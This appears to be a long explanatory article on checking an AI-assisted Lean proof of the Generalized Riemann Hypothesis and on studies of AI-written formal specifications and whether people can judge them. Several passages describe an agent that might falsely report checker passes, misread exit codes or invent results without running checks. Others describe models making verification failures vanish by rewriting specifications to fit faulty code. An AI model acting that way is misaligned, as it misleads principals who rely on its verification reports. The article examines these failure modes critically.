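The supplied versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof, meaning that they stopped without judging it, because they did not support one of its data types. Both ended with exit code 2. A program returns an exit code to report how it finished, conventionally 0 for success and any other number for failure, so a careless agent could easily have wrongly told its principal that two verified kernels had rejected the proof. It could also have left them out and wrongly reported that everything passed.

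lean4lean produced a similar false alarm. It gave up on five modules because their calculations exceeded its default limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. In both cases, somebody had to find out why a checker had not accepted the proof. Claude Code could help with that, but the detailed log lets other people confirm the explanation.

The communities gave particular weight to con-leche, which Breitner had just created, and to con-ron. Both come with proofs that also address the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. By the time of the certification, con-ron, presumably in a newer version, had accepted the export too.

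### The slow runs and the shorter proof

The official kernel uses only one thread and takes many hours to check a file this size. The certification on November 21 lists it among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier reports that, as of the morning of November 22, neither the official kernel's runs on the full export nor Comparator's kernel stages on the main proof had produced a verdict. The certification may refer to the module-by-module replay, which uses the same kernel, or to a run by another volunteer. Buzzard was waiting for Comparator to finish.

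It is unclear how those runs ended. They probably matter little, because several kernels had already accepted the full proof and none had rejected it. An agent asked about the proof on November 21 should still have mentioned that the runs were unfinished.

The whole set of checks did finish on a shorter version. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines in its compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking the compact edition on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 794 modules compiled, and Comparator confirmed the five statements. Six kernels accepted the proof: the ordinary and hardened official kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Comparator took five hours. The university's system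 did not allow Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox and got the same result.

The two releases state the five theorems in identical text but use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the definitions in both versions and found that the top-level definitions match but some lower-level ones differ. He noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This gap is small, since both versions are public and neither came from the prover.

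Rubinstein had also checked the original proof by November 21, again with Claude Code. That check included a full compilation, an axiom audit, a replay through the official kernel and a run of nanoda. Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log of both the problems and the results.

After this check, mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true but still have little idea why. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide for readers who want to study the argument. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

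### What a non-expert could repeat

Someone who knows no number theory can repeat most of the checking. Sutherland published the export, which is a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. The full Comparator run needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, but anyone can rent a machine that large by the hour. The steps are:

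1. Download and unpack the export and the challenge file.
2. Compute a hash of each file and compare it with the published one.
3. Run Comparator with the settings file that Sutherland supplies, which names the checkers able to read this proof.

A quicker option is to build the newest con-leche from its source code, which takes about two minutes, and use its comparison mode. The comparison needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes using 64 threads on Sutherland's machine. An agent could type all the commands for either option.

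A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Sutherland used SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two people's hashes match, they have the same file, even if one of them cannot understand it.

A matching hash doesn't show that the proof is valid, and if the same person publishes both the file and the hash, a match mainly shows that the download wasn't damaged. Many people compiled the source code separately and got the same export, which is stronger evidence. Sutherland's challenge file also had the same hash as one that a separate community project had published.

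Repeating the run can also produce harmless differences. Artificial Wasteland found that under Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems on its site depended on one more standard axiom than before. Nobody had edited the theorems, but a library proof they used had changed. An agent should therefore record which version of Lean it ran, and a principal should not assume every discrepancy is a sign of cheating.

The non-expert still has to trust the checkers, the computer, and the experts who confirmed that the 20 lines mean what they should. If an agent runs the check, the non-expert also has to trust its report, unless someone else has repeated the check.

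Claude helped find the proof, wrote con-leche and ran the checks for both Sutherland and Rubinstein. If Claude tended to report success too readily, that could have affected both sets of checks. But other people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, the logs, scripts and files are public, and many volunteers repeated parts of the work. Someone who suspected Claude could run the published commands by hand or ask an agent from another company to run them.

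### An agent that runs the checker

On the same day, AI models also judged a proof themselves. Torres reports that Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to look for problems in it and had written to Vakil about what they found.

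That was useful and much faster than human reading. But the models' objections were opinions about mathematics, so someone who understood the argument had to decide whether each one was right.

When an agent runs nanoda on Alpöge's proof, it reports what a program did with a file. The agent doesn't need to understand theta lifts, one of the proof's main tools, and its own view of the proof is irrelevant. It could still choose the wrong file, use an outdated checker, misread an exit code or invent the result. But someone who knows no number theory can expose any of these failures by running the same command.

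A principal who asks an agent whether the Riemann hypothesis has been proved should therefore find out whether the answer is an opinion or something they can check. "I have studied the proof and it is correct" is an opinion about 17 million lines that even their author cannot fully explain. A checkable answer would name the file and its hash, the checker and its version, the statement it compared, the exit code, and any checker that declined or had not finished. For example, the agent could say, "con-leche accepted the export whose hash begins 5ea74b91 and matched all five theorems to the challenge whose hash begins bd484ac9. The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not process the file."

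An agent could write those sentences without running the checks, since the hashes are on Sutherland's page. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because many other people ran the checks and published their results. But few other theorems will attract dozens of volunteers within a day. If a principal asks about an obscure lemma or a company's private software, their agent may be the only one that ever runs the checker, and the principal would need to arrange a second run.

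## Specifications written by AI for software

Anyone who doubted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could compare it with a conjecture that mathematicians had understood for more than a century. But someone who asks an agent for a program usually provides only a few sentences of ordinary language. Those sentences have to be turned into a formal specification before anyone can prove the program correct, and the agent often writes the specification as well as the program.

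A request may have more than one meaning. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another might want [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appeared more than once. A language model typically writes code for the first reading without asking. It could also write a specification for that reading and prove that the code meets it, but the second person would still have the wrong program.

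Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check, and argues that progress on this will determine whether AI makes software more reliable. AI writes code faster than people can review it, and many users now accept code without reading it. Checking the code against a specification could replace some of that review. Good tools for this already exist, but somebody has to supply the specification first.

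One study suggests that the proof can be harder to write than the specification. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, gave models 303 C functions with descriptions of their intended behavior and asked for the annotations a verifier needs. The models preserved what each function requires and guarantees in 92% of cases, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. The best of these models was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Provers have improved a lot since then, as EUREKA's results show, and Lahiri's argument gets stronger as proofs get easier.

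### How a specification goes wrong

A program's specification usually combines a precondition on the inputs with a postcondition on the outputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote several specifications for the simple task of returning any integer *y* larger than a given integer *x*. They tested each specification on three inputs, with six correct outputs and six wrong ones.

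| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* ≥ *x* | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | *y* = *x* + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| *x* > 0 | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| False | *y* > *x* | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The first specification is right, but the second is too weak because a program that returns *x* itself would meet it. AI models make this kind of mistake on real tasks. One programming problem requires pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. It therefore accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3.

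The third specification is too strong, because it rejects *x* + 2. This does little harm to the user, since any program that meets it also does what the user asked, but some correct programs will fail verification. If a specification rules out the only correct answer, every correct program will fail.

A stronger precondition, by contrast, makes a program easier to prove correct, because the program has fewer inputs to handle. The precondition in the last row is never true, so the specification is vacuous, meaning that every program meets it. Someone who tested only the postcondition would still give the specification a perfect score.

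A misplaced condition can make a specification almost as empty. Nair and colleagues found an example in CLEVER, a published set of test problems. Its reference specification for the area of a triangle restricts the answer only when the base is 0, so it allows an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification for the same problem used the right formula. Anyone who graded it against the reference would have marked a correct specification wrong.

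A specification can also repeat a mistake in the code it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, describe a program that counts the cells in a shape. The shape starts as one cell and grows at each step by adding every neighboring cell. The program correctly returned 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that required the output to equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. The proof was immediate because it established only that the program computes the formula in its own code. If the programmer had typed "+ 2" by mistake, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same mistake, and the proof would still have succeeded.

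### Specifications run on test cases

A specification is a logical formula, so people normally can't run it like a program. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) extended the Rust verifier Verus to compile many specifications into ordinary functions. Each function checks whether the specification accepts a given input and output.

Six models each had to write a specification, made up of a precondition and a postcondition, for 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. They had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. Each specification had to pass four kinds of hidden test. On average, each problem had 80 valid inputs and 78 correct outputs that the specification should accept, and 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs that it should reject.

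Most of the cases to reject came from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. These are more useful than random errors because they target mistakes that real programmers made.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests of what to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
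| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't. The three open models at the bottom scored low partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Developers have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

Many of the failures had little to do with how hard the program was to write. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. In one contest problem, all but one of the given rectangles are guaranteed to share a point, and the program has to find such a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this guarantee out of the precondition. A program would then have to find a point even when none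 exists, so nobody could prove that a correct program meets a proper postcondition.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent. For 75.6% of the problems, it wrote a specification that passed every test in at least one of three runs, but it did so in all three runs for only 34.8%.

Running the specifications exposed errors that a model missed when it read them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. Someone who asks an agent whether its specification is right gets this same kind of judgment.

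Tests can miss errors too, because a specification may be wrong only for inputs that nobody tried. Contest problems are also unusually easy to test. They come with precise descriptions and many test cases designed to cause failures, whereas a new request to an agent has neither.

Another way to test a specification is to prove that it accepts each correct output, but a weak prover can then make a good specification look bad. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 164 short programming tasks. Only 28% of the specifications by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed. But even for specifications that experts had written for the same tasks, the best model could prove all the correct cases only 30% of the time. The 28% therefore mostly reflects how hard the proofs were.

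### Specifications written beside faulty code

People usually want to verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. If the program is faulty, a good specification should make verification fail. Many studies of AI-written specifications instead start from correct programs and count every successful verification as a good result.

Wang and colleagues used 1,403 C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They showed three models the contest problem and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

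The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the share of verified programs that would be faulty if half of the submitted programs were faulty.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs verified | Faulty share of verified programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

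Across the three models, 185 faulty programs passed, although each verification was formally valid. Wang and colleagues classified 111 of the specifications as misled, meaning they followed the faulty code, and 74 as too weak.

A failed verification was not very informative either. For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs failed because they violated a specification that matched the problem. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors or described the problem wrongly. The exact proportions are uncertain because the researchers sorted the specifications automatically, running up to 40 test cases on each. The results agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150.

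Having the model work out the precondition and postcondition before it sees the code made almost no difference, perhaps because the model could still change them afterwards. The number of faulty programs with a good specification rose from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts by the three models. Adding rounds of repair, in which the model saw the verifier's response and could revise its specification, raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. When a program fails verification, the model has to decide whether the program or the specification is wrong, and it can make the failure go away by changing the specification to fit the program.

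Wang and colleagues got better results with an informal check called HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true at each point in a program, then judges whether the program solves the problem. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 using HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs were faulty, about 7% of its approvals would be wrong, compared with 13% for the formal method. The comparison is rough because the formal figures cover all 1,403 programs. Still, it suggests that a model's opinion of a program can be better evidence that the program is correct than a valid proof that it meets a specification the model wrote.

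### Translation back to English

Someone who can't read a specification could ask a model to explain it in English. But a model that has seen the original request may describe what the specification should guarantee instead of what it does guarantee. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to avoid this. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the request, and the second compares the translation with the request.

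In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification required the output to contain everything except the last element. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second pointed out that the program would remove an element from the wrong end.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of an English description and a formal text. Of these, 362 were specifications for short Dafny programs, and the rest were competition mathematics problems stated in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Most of the faulty pairs came from deliberate changes to the formal text. In about a third of all pairs, the researchers had rewritten the formal text without changing its meaning, so a model could not score well just by noticing edits. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs belonged to programs that passed verification.

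The scores below average two rates, the share of good pairs that the method accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it caught.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with hints about harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck, with the same hints | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

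Most of claimcheck's improvement over one model with hints came from fewer false alarms. The share of faulty pairs it caught rose only from 92.3% to 94.5% for Dafny and fell from 95.9% to 88.4% for Lean. This matters to a principal, who usually loses more from a missed error than from a false alarm.

Keeping the request from the translator did help, since claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs when Amster and colleagues showed the translator the request. But the method may become unnecessary as models improve. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91 and 95 when it only compared the two texts. A version of claimcheck in which this judge also saw the formal text scored within a point of the judge working alone with the hints.

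These were also fairly easy tests. The formal texts were short, and in Isabelle and Rocq most of the faulty statements were just the opposite of the correct one. Errors that models make by themselves may be harder to catch. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier test on Lean statements that models had written. On a standard measure of accuracy, translating back to English scored 0.65 and direct comparison scored 0.85.

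With a second model as the judge, claimcheck mostly moves the principal's trust from one model to two others. The principal could instead read the translation and make the comparison themselves, but they would still have to trust the translator and notice what the translation leaves out. For example, "The output is in increasing order" accurately translates the faulty sorting specification that accepts an empty list as output, and many readers would probably approve it.

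### Several specifications compared

An agent could instead write many specifications for the same request and keep the most common one. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small example. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, counting from 0, and to return −1 if there is none.

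Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. Eight were equivalent and wrong, because they always allowed −1 as an answer. Only five were correct, so the wrong version won the vote. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], the correct answer is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6. A faulty program that never checks position 1 returns −1, and the winning specification would accept that answer.

Dai and colleagues tried to make the errors less alike by having the model write each specification in two different formal languages. Their method works in four steps:

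1. The model writes several draft specifications for the task.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments in two different ways and uses the fragments as the building blocks of two small languages. Both languages can express every draft, but no draft has the same structure in both.
3. The model writes the specification separately in each language.
4. A solver tests whether the two versions mean the same thing, and the method accepts them only if they do.

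Because the structures differ, the model can't repeat the same formula in both languages. The researchers tested the method on two sets of programming tasks against three alternatives, including voting. The method raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set and 42.9% on the other, compared with the best alternative. Among accepted specifications that allowed every correct output tested, those from the new method rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs on the two sets, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative.

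None of these steps involves the non-expert. Agreement between the two versions can't show that the model understood the request. If it always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, it will probably write that in both languages, and the solver will correctly find that the versions match. Disagreement is more useful to the non-expert because it can reveal that the request was ambiguous, and the agent can then ask what they meant.

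### Questions about examples

Someone who can't read a specification can often say what a program should do with a particular input. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which they produce different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right.

If a user requests a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might show the user the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and a proposed output of [2, 2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. People with no programming experience might benefit less.

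Of the remedies tested here, examples give a non-expert the most direct say over what the specification should mean. But the agent has to include examples of incorrect outputs. A specification that is too weak still accepts every correct output, so a user who sees only correct outputs will find nothing wrong with it.

In Lahiri's example from the same task of finding shared elements, GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but it also accepts an empty result for any two lists. A user asked whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3] would say yes, and the specification would accept that answer. The error would appear only if someone asked whether the program may return an empty list instead. An automated test found the error by changing correct outputs and checking whether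 the specification still accepted them.

An agent could turn the same test into a question for its principal. It would search for an output that the specification accepts but the program doesn't produce, then ask whether that output is acceptable. It could also ask about cases where two specifications disagree. In the task about positions in a list, the agent could ask whether −1 is an acceptable answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. Someone who understood the task could answer without knowing any logic.

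Checking a specification against examples doesn't work when the principal doesn't know the right answer, as may happen with a tax calculation or a drug dose. A few examples also leave most inputs unchecked. And the agent has to test the precondition as well as the postcondition, because if no input meets the precondition, every program satisfies the specification, even when the postcondition correctly classifies every example output.

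## Experiments on whether people can judge a specification

Reading an AI-written specification, which is often proposed as a safeguard, protects people only if they notice when the specification is wrong.

Researchers have more often assumed that people can judge a specification than tested whether they can. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret specifications in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. None of the 25 reported an experiment in which anyone except its own authors tried to interpret a specification.

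### A game of capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Each participant saw a grid with the starting positions for a game of capture the flag. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. The participant also saw a specification that restricted how blue could move, and had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that satisfied the specification.

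Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 10 steps and to avoid red throughout. Many plans that satisfy it win the game. But blue could also reach the flag and stay there, so the specification does not guarantee a win.

Participants first read an explanation of the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases by choosing one of three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would let blue lose. They earned $0.67 for every right answer, with a bonus for the best scores.

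Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, since half of the specifications were valid. The scoring was slightly harsh, because participants who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about specifications that let blue lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To catch a specification that is too weak, a reader has to look for a plan that satisfies it and still loses.

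Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. Longer specifications were not significantly harder either, but all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

### Training and overconfidence

People who knew more about formal methods tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be perfect). Level of education was also linked to performance in the main statistical analysis, though a simpler test of that link fell just short of significance.

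The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. So a principal who asks a knowledgeable friend to read a specification can't learn much from how sure the friend sounds.

The experts may have lacked practice at this task. Siu and colleagues point out that people who work with formal methods spend much of their time constructing rules, and suggest that experience in finding ways around rules, which auditors and testers have, might help more. They also cite earlier research on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

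*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested whether people do better with active learning, a standard teaching method based on doing exercises. One group received no active learning, another received it without feedback, and a third received it with feedback. The average score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The score was higher than in the first experiment, but the teaching doesn't explain the increase, since people did about as well without it. Longer training might still work.

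### Programmers and AI-written assertions

Most programmers never use temporal logic. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) tested something much more familiar, assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a function's output must meet. Kaufman and Murali recruited 86 people who could read the programming language Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw 10 short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an AI-written assertion. They told participants to assume that the function was correct and asked whether the assertion was correct too.

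Participants accurately judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Random guessing between the two answers would get about 50% of each right. Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it required [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 10% noticed it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

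These rates make it possible to estimate how much a review would help. Suppose an AI gets 10% of its assertions wrong, and a programmer with average accuracy reviews all of them:

- Of every 1,000 assertions, 900 are correct, and the programmer approves about 665 of these.
- The other 100 are incorrect, and the programmer approves about 51 of these.
- About 7% of the approved assertions are therefore wrong (51 out of 716).

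The review reduces the error rate only from 10% to 7%, and the programmer throws out 235 correct assertions in the process.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. Taking more time may help, since participants spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. But they may also have spent the extra time checking a problem they had already found.

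The experiment provides less evidence about assertions that are too weak, which are a bigger danger to someone relying on a proof. Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected some correct output, so one that accepted every correct output and many wrong ones counted as correct. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could detect, but the correlation was only 0.18, so the ratings would be a poor way to find a missing condition.

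The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

### English comments beside the assertion

Many AI tools explain their code in English, and Kaufman and Murali expected this to help. They showed each assertion either alone or with one of four kinds of comment:

- an exact comment, which meant the same as the assertion
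- an over-specified comment, which added a condition
- an under-specified comment, which left one out
- an incorrect comment, which did both

Comments did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, even when the comments were exact. Participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none.

Under-specified comments were the most harmful. For the shared-elements function, such a comment might mention that the result is sorted and comes from both lists but not that it has no repeats. Participants were significantly less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones. Accuracy was also lower than with no comment (54.3% versus 62.7%), though that difference could be due to chance. Participants given under-specified comments were significantly more confident than those given no comment. Kaufman and Murali report no similar drop in accuracy for over-specified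 or incorrect comments.

This is a problem for any plan to translate a specification back into English for its user. A translation that leaves something out can make the reader feel they understand the specification without helping them judge it.

Some designs depend heavily on this kind of reading. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, which checks programs that configure other computers. Astrogator states the user's request in a precise, English-like language, and the user is supposed to confirm that this version is right. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of correct programs and identified 92% of incorrect ones. Those figures measure the verifier, and they are only useful if the user has confirmed the right request.

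English descriptions of assertions can help with a different task, understanding a program. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, had an AI write C programs together with assertions about them. A separate tool checked each assertion, and if it passed, the system added it to the code as a comment. In a user study with 400 completed tasks, people understood programs better with these comments than without them.

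The two results are compatible, because Viverra's users didn't have to judge whether the comments were true. The tool had already established that they were, at least for a version of the program whose loops ran only a limited number of times. But a comment may be true of a program that does the wrong thing, as "the output is in order" was of the sorting routine that returned nothing.

### How programmers looked for errors

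To find out how people reach these judgments, Kaufman and Murali asked 10 more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, all with exact comments. The programmers got 11 of the 50 answers wrong.

Programmers found it easiest to judge assertions that they could compare with the description piece by piece. For example, they tended to notice when the description required three whole numbers but the assertion never mentioned whole numbers. They relied on intuition in 12 answers, and 7 of these were wrong.

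Programmers who decided that an assertion was incorrect usually worked through an example on which it failed, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Those who thought an assertion looked fine had little reason to search for such an example, so it would help if software found one for them.

### Ratings from seventeen reviewers

Many papers on AI-written specifications ask people for ratings instead of testing whether they can find errors. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that writes specifications for C programs. They asked 17 graduate students trained in the notation to rate, from 1 to 5, how well specifications for 14 functions captured what each function was meant to do. Each function had five specifications, four written by AI tools and one reference written by people, and the students didn't know which was which.

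The table compares these ratings with each tool's recall on a larger set of programs. Recall measures how much of the reference specifications a tool's own specifications captured.

| Source of specification | Average rating | Recall, using GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| Human-written reference | 3.95 | Standard for comparison |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 16% |

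The students could clearly tell very poor specifications from good ones, but they rated SpecGen's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. SpecGen's had missed 40% of what the reference specifications contained. The comparison is rough because the students saw only functions that every tool had produced a specification for, and these may have been easier than the rest.

Ma and colleagues may be right to conclude that people find SpecSyn's specifications meaningful and useful, but this doesn't show that the students would have caught an error. Nobody planted errors for them to find, and a rating of 4 can't be marked right or wrong like the answer "this assertion is incorrect". A specification that lacks one condition looks almost the same as a complete one, so it can easily get the same rating. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were as confident about the assertions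 they misjudged as about the ones they judged correctly, and they would presumably have given many of the misjudged ones good ratings too.

### Specifications drawn or clicked

Another approach lets people state what they want in a form they already understand, so they don't have to judge a specification someone else wrote.

In an early experiment, Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (*VISPEC*, 2015) tested a drawing tool for requirements such as "in the first 40 seconds, vehicle speed should always be less than 160". They gave 20 students and 10 engineers a 90-second tutorial, then asked them to turn ten English sentences into diagrams, which the tool converted into temporal logic. Experts graded the results from 1 to 5. Students averaged 4.43 and engineers 4.76.

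This is encouraging, but the sentences already contained every number and condition, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Hoxha and colleagues also treated a grade of 3 as acceptable, although it meant that the formula was wrong but easy for an expert to fix. Participants also seemed unaware of their mistakes.

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to web applications that people create by describing them to an AI. These people mostly judge an application by using it, which can be misleading. The paper gives the example of a shop that displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a promotional code but never changes the total.

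To guard against this, the user opens the application in FlowCheck and clicks the button that applies the code, then the total. This creates a constraint that clicking the button must update the total. The user can also require that the new total depends on the code entered, that it is still there after the page reloads, or that a button never changes some other part of the page. FlowCheck translates each constraint into a search of the application's source code for any path that breaks it. The same source code and constraints always give the same result.

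In a test, an AI agent introduced 30 faults into four applications. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. The best of three AI models, Claude Opus 4.7, found 26 when asked to look for bugs. Models sometimes noticed a fault but dismissed it. For example, a button in one application did nothing for some customers, and a model dismissed this as code that would never run.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because FlowCheck was given the exact constraints to check and the models were not. The researchers had written those constraints first and had the agent break about half of them. The test shows that FlowCheck can check a constraint once somebody has stated it, but not whether ordinary users would state the right ones. Vir and colleagues had not yet tested FlowCheck on users.

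FlowCheck also covers only some kinds of failure. Vir and colleagues first had three AI systems build and modify four applications and found 23 distinct failures. FlowCheck's constraints could fully express 11 of them. FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not the arithmetic, so a shop that took 80% off a price instead of 20% could pass. It also can't fully check applications built with popular frameworks such as React, which create most of the page while the application runs.

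An AI can also write the constraints, which saves the user work, but the user then again has to judge a specification they did not write. FlowCheck draws each constraint as lines between visible parts of the page. These drawings may be much easier to judge than a formula, but this also needs testing.

### Choosing between examples

The capture-the-flag participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier study in which people only had to decide whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and those people did better. But they were students and researchers who already knew the notation, and they chose between two answers instead of three, so the ease of judging a single example may not explain the whole difference. They too did worse when the right answer was no.

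*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, describes PICK, which asks users about examples on which AI-written candidates give different results, much as TiCoder does for programs. It works for text-matching patterns, access-control rules, and a form of temporal logic. PICK drops a candidate once it has conflicted with the user's answers twice.

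In one run, a user wanted a pattern that recognizes file paths on Unix computers, and an AI wrote four candidates:

| Text | User's answer | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| ../a/ | Accept | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| /a | Accept | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| // | Reject | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

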